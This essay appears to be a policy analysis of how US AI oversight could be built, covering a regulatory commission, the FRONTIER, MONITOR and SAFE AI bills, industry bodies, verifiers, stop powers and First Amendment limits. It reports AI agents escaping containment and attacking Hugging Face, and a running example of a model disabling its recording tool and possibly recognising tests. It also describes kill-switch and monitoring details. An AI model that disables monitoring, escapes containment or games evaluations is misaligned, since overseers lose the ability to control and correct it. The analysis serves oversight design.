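A government agency can make every developer cooperate, even those that would never volunteer. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the law professor Cass Sunstein (2026) wants Congress to create one immediately. He suggests five members and a chair, because a group deliberates more than a single leader and brings in more points of view. The commission could investigate companies, demand regular reports, write rules and impose fines, and courts could review its rules and penalties. It could issue emergency orders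 against imminent or catastrophic threats. It might have to publish a first report on the dangers within 90 days. Sunstein is undecided about whether it should license AI companies or charge them for its costs.

The export controls of June 2026 are the best argument for an agency of this kind. LawAI points out that, even if the danger justified the order, officials had to improvise with powers not designed for frontier AI, and they gave Anthropic no due process. A commission with explicit emergency powers could have acted just as fast, under criteria Anthropic already knew.

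The main objection to a commission is that politicians might control it. Congress traditionally protected regulators by making them independent, meaning the president could remove a commissioner only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. Sunstein thinks Congress probably can no longer do this, because the Supreme Court has recently rejected the idea of independent agencies, except for the Federal Reserve and perhaps a few others. If he is right, a president could dismiss a commissioner for blocking a friendly company's model or for refusing to block a critic's.

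Sunstein suggests that the president might publicly promise to respect the commissioners' independence. Nobody could enforce the promise, though breaking it would be embarrassing. Congress could add a protection that doesn't depend on the president's goodwill by requiring the commission to publish the reasons for its decisions, which companies could challenge in court. This would not stop the president from firing a commissioner, but it would make politically motivated decisions easier to spot and overturn.

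### The bills in Congress

Senator Mark Warner tried to create an AI Safety Board through his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz objected, and the Senate then left Washington, which Warner expected to last until after the midterm elections (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Since there was no vote, nobody knows how many other senators would have opposed the bill.

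The three bills under discussion in December would put the new regulator inside the Commerce Department. This avoids the constitutional problem by giving up the regulator's independence, since the president can dismiss the Commerce Secretary at any time.

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the first version of FRONTIER in July. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes its three tiers. Any company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A "large" developer, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, would also need a safety framework, an annual independent audit and a place on a federal register. A third tier covered "very large" developers. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, adds that the spending total includes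 affiliates, so a company could not stay under the threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries.

This comes close to the spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan favour. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion a year in research costs would owe the full duties under FRONTIER and only the lighter ones under California's SB 53. But a company that never trained a model above 10^26 operations would owe nothing under either.

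Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, from 3 December, goes further by requiring approval before a company can release an advanced model. Schiff (2026) had written in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, that independent monitors inside AI companies were one of the most promising suggestions he had heard, and he wanted a law requiring every company to accept them.

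SAFE AI, from Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Under the bill, government evaluators would test a model both before staff started using it and before release. In the running example, officials would have examined the model in June, a month before it switched off the recording tool. According to Hashim and colleagues, the bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, and let CAISI require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow.

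| | FRONTIER (Trahan's revision) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department, with a large role for CAISI |
| Who examines the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main powers | Can block dangerous models; sets no binding safety standards | Must approve each advanced model before release | Sets safety standards, imposes civil penalties, blocks releases, limits the pace of development |
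| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

The last row reflects a change of mind in Congress. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden state law in three areas. Representative Scott Peters praised its uniform standards as an alternative to fifty sets of rules in a press release from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Jacobs now describes SAFE AI as "a floor – not a ceiling" in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Companies would face more paperwork under this approach, but the states would provide some protection if a president weakened the federal regulator, which matters more when that agency cannot be independent.

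Time is a problem for all the bills. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors must then reintroduce anything it has not passed. SAFE AI would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. If major models keep coming out about every 110 days, roughly five more would be released before the evaluators started work. A new regulator needs time to hire staff and write standards, but much less time to set up a register of models in internal use, so Congress could introduce the registration duty first.

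### An industry body

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body led by the United States. Developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Companies would take part voluntarily at first. Once the process had been shown to work, every company would have to go through it before deploying a frontier model in the United States.

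Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that brokerage firms fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. The attraction of this model is access to expertise, because developers already employ most of the people who understand frontier models, and an industry body could borrow them or match their salaries. It could also revise its tests in weeks, without waiting for a legislature.

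The White House considered a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then decided to go ahead without the government. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan AI safety body, The Information reports*, says they hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The reports do not explain how it would enforce any of this.

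### How FINRA and the nuclear institute enforce their rules

FINRA can enforce its rules because expelling a firm closes its business. US law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to be a member. FINRA examines each of its more than 3,000 members at least once every four years and can demand documents and testimony. A broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry. FINRA can also fine or suspend firms. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties, and a firm that loses its appeal can go to court.

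In November 2024, a federal appeals court held in a preliminary ruling that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body may not use government power unsupervised. A private AI oversight body that could keep a model off the American market would probably face the same rule, so it would need a public regulator ready to review its decisions quickly.

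Having two overseers does not guarantee that either will act. FINRA found in 2009 that it had received credible warnings from at least five sources about Allen Stanford's $7 billion investment fraud years before the scheme collapsed. Some SEC examiners had suspected Stanford since 1997.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry set up after Three Mile Island, has no legal power over its members. About every two years, it sends a team that includes staff from other power companies to each plant and grades the plant from 1 to 5. It doesn't make the grades public, but it reveals them at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, where those with bad results have to face their peers. A poor grade also raises the plant's insurance premiums, and operators know that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a plant down.

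That last threat mattered at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where peer pressure worked much better once the regulator had shut the plant. The institute had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to close after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent a scathing assessment of the company's leadership, and the company's chairman and president both left early in 1988.

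The nuclear institute had two advantages that an AI body would lack. In 1979, American power companies were mostly local monopolies, so one lost little by helping another run its reactors safely. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers. The institute and FINRA's predecessor also started alongside existing public regulators. The Standards Authority would start without one, and its founders could leave whenever a rule became too expensive. With six equal members, one departure would remove a sixth of the budget, whereas losing a typical firm would barely affect FINRA's.

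Like nuclear operators, AI developers have one reason to watch each other, which is that a disaster at one company could bring strict rules for all. That reason may matter less to a company in the month before an important launch.

### Five unresolved questions

Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* accepts that a body like FINRA could be a reasonable answer, but identifies five questions that its designers must settle:

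- **Independence.** If companies fund their own examiners, the examiners may become lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before 2008 when banks paid them to rate their products. Public members outnumber industry members on FINRA's board, but even public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time.
- **National security.** The body would discover things that are themselves state secrets, which FINRA has never had to handle. With early access to every company's models, it would be an outstanding target for spies. If intelligence agencies controlled it too tightly, it could become their private subsidiary. If they kept it away from sensitive subjects, an adversary might discover a dangerous ability first.
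- **Legitimacy.** Allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo may not accept standards from an American body that American companies pay for. The public may not trust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.
- **Access and talent.** Companies now decide what outsiders can examine, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. Few people can test frontier models well, and most of them work for the companies.
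- **Measurement.** Models outgrow the tests, test results often omit their margin of error, and a certificate means little once the model has changed.

The article proposes separating the work into three parts. People without industry funding would define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that already develops common AI tests. Other organisations would run the evaluations.

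This arrangement addresses independence well, because a company gains most by influencing the standard, and a generous standard helps it at every later test. But access still depends on the companies' goodwill unless a law guarantees it, and rearranging institutions can't solve the measurement problem.

### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Members of an industry safety body could break this law if they used it to coordinate launch delays, learn one another's plans, or write a standard that a cheaper rival cannot meet.

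In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit used a vote on safety standards to block a competing product. A fire-safety association was about to approve plastic conduit in its model electrical code, which many American states and cities adopted as law. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastic manufacturer sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in its favour in 1988. An AI body whose members all sold closed models could similarly make a testing rule that no developer of open-weight models could satisfy.

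Safety is only a partial defence under antitrust law. Courts usually weigh a technical standard's benefits against the damage to competition, so an honest, open process for setting tests should survive a challenge. An agreement to stop competing is much riskier. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard from engineers who had banned competitive bidding because, they said, low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. It refused to consider the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers who agreed among themselves to slow down would have to defend themselves with almost the same argument.

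Public supervision would also lower the antitrust risk. In 2007 the Supreme Court blocked an antitrust case against a group of investment banks, partly because the SEC already regulated the conduct at issue. Hassabis's plan, in which a regulator would supervise the body, is therefore legally safer than the version the companies adopted after the White House dropped out. Congress could also write a narrow antitrust exemption modelled on the Defense Production Act, which lets competitors coordinate under government supervision when national defence requires it. Medical suppliers used the Act this way during the COVID-19 pandemic.

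### Licensed private verifiers

Independent verification organisations (IVOs) are private bodies that the government licenses to examine AI developers. They test the models and inspect the company, and the regulator acts on their findings. The regulator also decides which organisations qualify and can withdraw the licence of any that does poor work. With IVOs, the government needs fewer technical staff than if it ran every test itself, and several organisations can try different methods.

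The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for this approach over giving CAISI money for testing. Nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a powerful model safe, so somebody has to develop the science quickly and keep revising it. The best independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which have to negotiate for access. Guaranteed demand for verification would attract investment and talent to the field.

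The lack of reliable tests can also be an argument against licensing. A licence suggests competence, and customers may trust a verifier's approval more than the underlying methods deserve. Bridge inspectors, by contrast, qualified after engineers understood bridges. Verifiers could reduce this danger by publishing their methods and stating what they could not test. The regulator could also use their findings as evidence at first, and make approval depend on them only when the tests had improved. MONITOR would give these findings much more weight from the start.

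Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer and its models. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the law, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The draft would also override some state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers it much weaker than FRONTIER, mainly because it would let the government block so little.

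The rule about fees would stop a company from buying a particular result, but not from looking for a lenient verifier. Suppose there are five verifiers, each with a 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent. If the developer can consult all five in private and show the regulator only the most favorable result, the chance that at least one passes the model is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. If the developer must register its choice of verifier before testing and cannot change it, the chance stays at 10%. Letting the regulator assign verifiers, as in the Gujarat pollution trial, would also stop verifiers from competing to be lenient.

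Interest in verifiers extends beyond Congress. In October 2026, News From The States reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory audits by outside evaluators, while lawmakers were still learning about the job and its pitfalls.

### An international body

A national overseer cannot inspect a foreign developer, and strict rules in one country may help rivals elsewhere. An international body could give governments reason to believe that others are keeping to the same limits. It could also share expertise with countries that will never have their own testing centre.

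On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for tighter control of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They said companies should accept mandatory tests before release, involving outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. They also said governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members should consider a new body to set standards, verify that countries follow them, and convene governments when AI reaches agreed levels of capability.

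The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. The United States and China, home to nearly all frontier developers, did not sign, and neither did Britain, France, Japan or India. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there would reach their developers, but each country would probably have to enforce it at home.

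Supporters of an international body often point to the IAEA's nuclear inspectors, who compare countries' records of nuclear material with what they find at the sites. Traditionally, they have aimed to detect the loss of eight kilograms of plutonium, officially enough for a bomb, within a month, or three months if it is still in spent fuel. The agency can set such targets because it knows roughly how long a country would need to turn each material into a weapon. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, and monitoring chips in data centres, as Belfield proposes, would reveal little about what the models trained on them could do.

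The IAEA cannot force a country to comply. It can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon less than four years later. But the agency had found discrepancies in North Korea's plutonium records in 1992, which gave other governments years of warning.

A bigger difference is who accepts inspection. Most countries without nuclear weapons have agreed to let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept inspections only at sites they offer. An AI agreement on those terms would exempt the United States and China, where almost every company worth inspecting is based. A useful AI treaty would therefore have to begin with the leading powers, which have the most secrets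 to protect.

### Comparing the forms

| Form | Independence | Expertise | Speed | Secrecy | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public agency | From companies: fairly good. From the president: weak | Limited by public salaries and slow hiring | Slow to create; fast in an emergency if the law allows | Can handle classified findings | Strong |
| Industry body under a regulator | Weak unless outsiders control the board and standards | Strong | Fast to create and to change its rules | Members may be reluctant to share with rivals | Strong if membership is compulsory, otherwise weak |
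| Licensed verifiers | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Potentially strong, but scarce now | Moderate; each must qualify | Several organisations would hold sensitive material | Comes from the regulator that uses their findings |
| International body | From any one company: good. From governments: limited | Depends on what members lend it | Very slow | Hard, since members include rivals | Usually depends on national enforcement |

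The public agency is the hardest to do without. An industry body needs a regulator to make membership compulsory, review expulsions and reduce its antitrust risk. Verifiers need a regulator to license them and act on their reports. Even an international agreement would need national officials to enter the data centres.

An agency can still delegate some of the work, but it should keep the power to demand records, choose the verifiers and decide what to do about a finding, because a company gains most by controlling those. Verifiers could run most of the tests, and the agency could repeat a sample of them. An industry body could spread good practice as the nuclear institute does, by sending engineers from one developer to examine another's controls, though the companies would have to hide their most valuable methods from the visiting engineers.

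After the July fault in the running example, an industry body could warn the other developers to look for the same behaviour. A verifier could test whether the company's repair works. If the company refused to cooperate with either, only the agency could force it to.

Under this division, a developer might have to explain the same fault to four organisations, and each might assume that another was dealing with it. A single reporting form and one official in charge of each case would help. Secrets would also be harder to keep, so a method for attacking a power station should probably go straight to the agency, while the industry body receives only a warning that the ability exists.

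The weaker a form of oversight is legally, the sooner it is likely to arrive. Under the White House Accord, companies were due to hire auditors by the end of December 2026, and the Standards Authority may open early in 2027. Legislation will take longer, and a treaty longer still. Early voluntary bodies could train inspectors and try out tests that a regulator later adopts. But companies could also use these bodies to argue that no regulator is necessary, so Congress has a reason to settle the right of access before voluntary arrangements become the norm.

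## When should an overseer be able to stop development?

An overseer with a right of access can find a dangerous fault, but the company can still ignore it. METR's team at Anthropic, for example, can warn and publish but cannot halt a training run. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider such an evaluator closer to an auditor than to a bank supervisor, who can issue an order when a bank ignores a warning. They would give an outside team authority over three decisions: starting a training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of ability, and letting agents work outside an isolated environment. The person holding this authority would not report to the company's chief executive. A contract could create this arrangement before any law did.

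Officials must also be willing to use their powers. Switzerland's financial regulator had expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed over a weekend in March 2023. The regulator had used many of its powers, but never the strongest.

Unlimited power to stop AI development would also be dangerous. An official could halt a harmless model by mistake, punish a company for criticising the president, or delay one developer until a rival caught up. Even a justified halt can hurt hospitals and businesses that depend on the model. And if any reported fault could lead to a ruinous stop order, staff would have a reason to report fewer faults.

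### From a question to a block on release

An overseer with several limited powers can match its response to the evidence. The triggers and time limits in this table are illustrative.

| Step | Possible trigger | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | A serious alert stays unexplained for a day | Any member of the supervisory team | Company answers within 24 hours |
| Warning | The answer is late or unconvincing | Team leader | Company replies within three days |
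| Order to correct | A safeguard has a confirmed fault | Team leader | Repair within 14 days |
| Limit on internal deployment | A model evades monitoring or exceeds its permissions | Official on duty, then the agency's head | Seven days, plus one extension of 14 |
| Halt to training | The run is not contained, or a fault could pass to a new model | Agency's head | 14 days, then a court decides |
| Block on release | Safeguards cannot contain a dangerous ability | Agency's head, after independent tests | 30 days, then a court decides |

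Stronger measures need stronger evidence because they cost more. Suppose a fault could cause $2 billion of damage, and either of two measures would prevent it. Limiting the model's internal use costs the company $2 million, so it is worthwhile if the chance of damage is above 0.1%. Halting a large training run costs $100 million, so it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 5%. An official who puts the chance at 1% should limit the model's use immediately and gather more evidence before halting the run.

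Blocking a release comes last because it affects customers and revenue. The company could still use the model internally, so an overseer worried about that should restrict internal use directly, even if the release is months away.

OpenAI took this kind of step itself in July 2026, when it paused staff access to a model built for long tasks. It then added a monitor that can pause the model's work and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false. This is convenient for minor alarms, but after a serious one, a second person should have to agree to let the model continue, since the user may be in a hurry to finish the task.

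All six steps can be part of a permanent system of oversight, even though particular events trigger them. Officials would already know which models the company was using, and the company would know in advance what each event could lead to, which Anthropic did not know in June 2026.

### Fixed thresholds and human judgement

American stock exchanges adopted automatic trading halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading normally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020. Because the halts were automatic, nobody had to decide whether to stop trading during a panic, and no company could complain that officials had singled it out.

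China introduced similar halts on 4 January 2016, at falls of 5% and 7%. Many investors seem to have hurried to sell before a halt, which pushed prices closer to the threshold. The market crossed both thresholds on two of the first four trading days, and regulators suspended the scheme that week. An AI developer might likewise rush a risky experiment before a model reached a threshold, or avoid running a test that would show it had done so.

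A share index is also much easier to measure than a dangerous ability. As Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, a fixed rule moves discretion to the people who define the trigger and check whether a company has reached it. But leaving everything to judgement is also risky. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA delayed grounding the fleet even though it had the power to do so and an alarming estimate of future accidents.

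A sensible compromise is to let a clear event start a short pause automatically and have people decide whether to extend it. Unauthorised internet access, altered activity logs and disabled monitoring are all easier to establish than whether a model has reached a "critical" level of ability. The automatic pause must be short, because some of these events will turn out to be harmless.

### OpenAI's two pauses

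OpenAI's first pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, dates the training pause to late July, although OpenAI did not announce it until 18 August.

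According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's framework had committed it in advance to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking. But that threshold may not have triggered the pause. OpenAI says it determined only on 7 August that its Astra model might have that level of ability, and if Kahn's date is right, the pause had already begun, perhaps because of earlier signs or the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders therefore cannot tell exactly what would make the company pause again.

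OpenAI restarted its research gradually. Staff checked each type of work separately and prioritized moving safety research into more secure environments. When the company announced the pause, its largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant amount of other work were still on hold.

The second pause began on 20 September, after an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. This time it covered training, evaluations and the use of the most capable models with tools. Kahn reports that before restarting, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then attack its own defences again to look for others. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI also decided to start a fresh run with better alignment methods rather than resume training the model involved.

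OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after adding blocks at two independent layers of its network defences and deciding for itself that it had done enough. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, announced several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. This does not prove that the restart was reckless, since any large system has flaws, but an overseer could have made an outside test a condition of restarting.

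The September incident also exposed a weakness in an internal OpenAI rule, which nobody outside the company had the authority to enforce. Under the rule, which OpenAI announced in August, staff should pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. This run continued for two and a half hours after someone acknowledged the alert. If that alert was top-priority, OpenAI broke the rule within five weeks of announcing it.

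OpenAI has since made the halt much faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system connected to every research job that runs a model. It stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops it if Control Room fails. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains that the halt works in the computing infrastructure, so individual researchers don't have to build a stop function into their programs. OpenAI is trying to remove the 35-second delay, which comes from temporarily stored permissions.

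If staff detected a similar incident after 15 minutes, used the full 30 minutes to assess it and then ordered a halt, the work would stop after about 46 minutes, compared with nearly three hours in September. Detection and assessment would take 45 of those minutes, so removing the last 35 seconds would make little difference.

An official should probably order the company to use such a switch rather than operate it remotely, because a remote connection would give hackers a way to interfere with training. The overseer could hold surprise drills to check that the company obeys quickly. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly want companies to show that they have used their stop powers, or tested them in front of independent observers.

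A voluntary pause does not bind competitors. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered its safeguards good enough to prevent the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic may have been right, but a public overseer could have tested that claim. OpenAI has said it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

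### A stop power in practice

Suppose an overseer had the powers in the table when the model in the running example switched off its recording tool. The trigger is a model in internal use disabling a monitoring tool without permission, whether or not the model has done any damage.

An engineer notices the fault on 10 July, and an automatic feed alerts the supervisory team the same day. The official on duty asks for an explanation within 24 hours. The company replies that the tool was slowing the task down, but it cannot account for everything the model did while the tool was off. On 11 July the official suspends the model's permission to change software. Staff can still ask the model questions and study its behaviour.

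The agency's head must confirm the limit within 72 hours, or it lapses. If confirmed, it lasts until 18 July. The head can extend it once, to 1 August, by giving written reasons. After that, only a court can extend it.

To restore the model's permissions sooner, the company must reconstruct the missing activity from separate records and show that the model can no longer switch off the tool. The company must also put the model in an isolated copy of the old system, where the tool can still be switched off, and give it 300 opportunities to repeat the fault. If the model never repeats it and the trials are independent, the company can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%, because a model that failed 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The model might recognise the test, so the overseer also examines a random sample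 of its ordinary work.

The company can appeal at any time to a three-person panel, which includes a technical expert from outside the agency and must rule within five days. The limit stays in force during the appeal. If the investigation shows that the model had been grading answers for its successor, the agency's head can separately order a halt to that training run. Otherwise the company gets the permissions back as soon as it meets the conditions.

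### The dispute over unofficial licensing

The federal government restricted models in 2026 without a procedure like this. The Center for American Progress argues that the government's actions, including the export controls on Anthropic and the limited release of GPT-5.6, amount to a licensing system that Congress never authorised. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration asked to approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer.

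The think tank warns that such a system could allow serious abuses. For example, the government might secretly give one political party early access to a new model, or delay one company's release while approving a release by a rival in which the president's family had invested. The think tank does not claim that either has happened.

The administration can defend itself by pointing to the clause in Executive Order 14409 that disclaims compulsory licensing, and to OpenAI's agreement to the request. There is also a practical case for acting, since a government that learns of a dangerous hacking ability may not have time to wait for a law. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them.

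Trump is right that the order creates no legal duty to submit a model, but after the export controls on Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. The arrangement is worse than a proper licence in one respect, because a licence applicant can normally read the criteria, get written reasons for a refusal and appeal.

De Mooy proposes five tests for a legitimate review. The last column compares them with what the public knew about federal practice in late 2026.

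| Test | What De Mooy wants | Federal practice |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Public categories of dangerous ability and a clear standard of evidence, so that a developer can predict a review before training ends | The NSA's director decides, using a classified test |
| Time limit | A maximum period, after which the company may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power | Up to 30 days, with no public rules on when the period starts or what happens when it ends |
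| Access | Published criteria for the organisations that get a model early | About 100 organisations had access by August, with no published criteria |
| Appeal | Written reasons, a way to get the restriction lifted and review by another authority | No published procedure |
| Public reporting | Yearly figures on reviews and their outcomes, and prompt notice of any restriction | A secret framework, and a pause in CAISI's public reports |

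De Mooy would also limit reviewers to five outcomes: approval, approval with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed delay to gather evidence, or a restriction under a named legal power. This would make it harder for officials to leave a company waiting without ever refusing permission. If officials repeatedly failed to report on their work, the scheme would expire or return to Congress for renewal.

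The most debatable part of the plan is that it lets a company release its model when the review period ends, as the 1938 drug law did with medicines. This stops a slow agency from blocking a product indefinitely, but a company could withhold important evidence until the last day. The review period should therefore pause while officials wait for information they have reasonably requested.

### What the Constitution allows

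The First Amendment protects speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government blocks speech before anyone can hear it. Developers could argue that a licensing law imposes prior restraint on their models. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think approval regulation would probably survive such a challenge.

Mark and Scher first distinguish between a model's training algorithms, its weights and its outputs. Courts would probably protect training algorithms as speech, because people write them and use them to communicate ideas to one another. Mark and Scher expect courts not to protect weights, because weights are instructions to a machine and people don't read them to learn what their author thinks. Text that someone produces with a model probably counts as that person's own speech.

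Mark and Scher think that even if a court treated a model or its output as protected speech, it would allow an approval system with proper procedures. The Supreme Court described such procedures in 1965, when it struck down Maryland's system for approving films. It held that a censor must decide within a short, fixed period and then go to court to justify a ban, and that the court must rule promptly. A secret review with no clear end would be hard to defend under this standard.

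The law is still unsettled on whether blocking a model would violate the First Amendment. In the 1990s a mathematician challenged government licensing of his encryption software and won in the lower courts, but the case never produced a binding precedent. Users could also argue that blocking a model deprives them of what they might learn from it, since the First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers. The government would have a stronger case for blocking a model because of its hacking ability than because of its political answers.

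Restricting research would be harder to defend. Mark and Scher say that if the government classified AI research to keep it secret, it would have to prove that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

Mark and Scher see administrative law as the main obstacle to approval regulation. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim a power of great economic or political importance. Congress would therefore need to pass a new law, and the normal process for writing detailed rules might then be too slow for AI. They consider due process objections minor, but advise Congress to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

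### Approval or an emergency power

Under mandatory approval, as in the MONITOR bill, the company has to produce convincing evidence, and a hesitant regulator cannot let a dangerous product through by failing to act. This is an advantage when a release could not be reversed.

However, the delays would add up. If five developers each released a major model every 110 days, the regulator would have about 17 decisions to make a year, and a 30-day review would take up more than a quarter of the time between one developer's releases. Every decision would also give politicians a chance to favour or punish a company, and each approval would depend on tests that are still unreliable.

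An emergency power leaves companies free to work until officials find a specific danger, so it interferes with fewer harmless projects. It can apply during training and internal deployment as well as at release. But it is useful only if officials learn of the danger in time and are prepared to act, which requires a standing overseer.

The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress may need to give the president a temporary power of this kind, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The override would be weaker than it sounds because, since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress has generally had to pass a new law to cancel an executive action, and the president can veto that law.

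An expiry date also achieves little if the official who imposed a restriction can keep renewing it. Presidents must renew national emergencies every year, yet the one President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. An emergency restriction on AI should therefore end automatically unless a court extends it based on new evidence. The company would then not need a vote in Congress to get its model back.

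For most models, the emergency power is the better choice while tests remain unreliable, provided an overseer already has access to the developers. Publishing the weights of a model with exceptional hacking or biological abilities is different, because nobody can recall the copies. Requiring approval only for that step would limit the delay to the point where a mistake would be hardest to undo, but officials would still need a defensible test of which models were dangerous enough to qualify.
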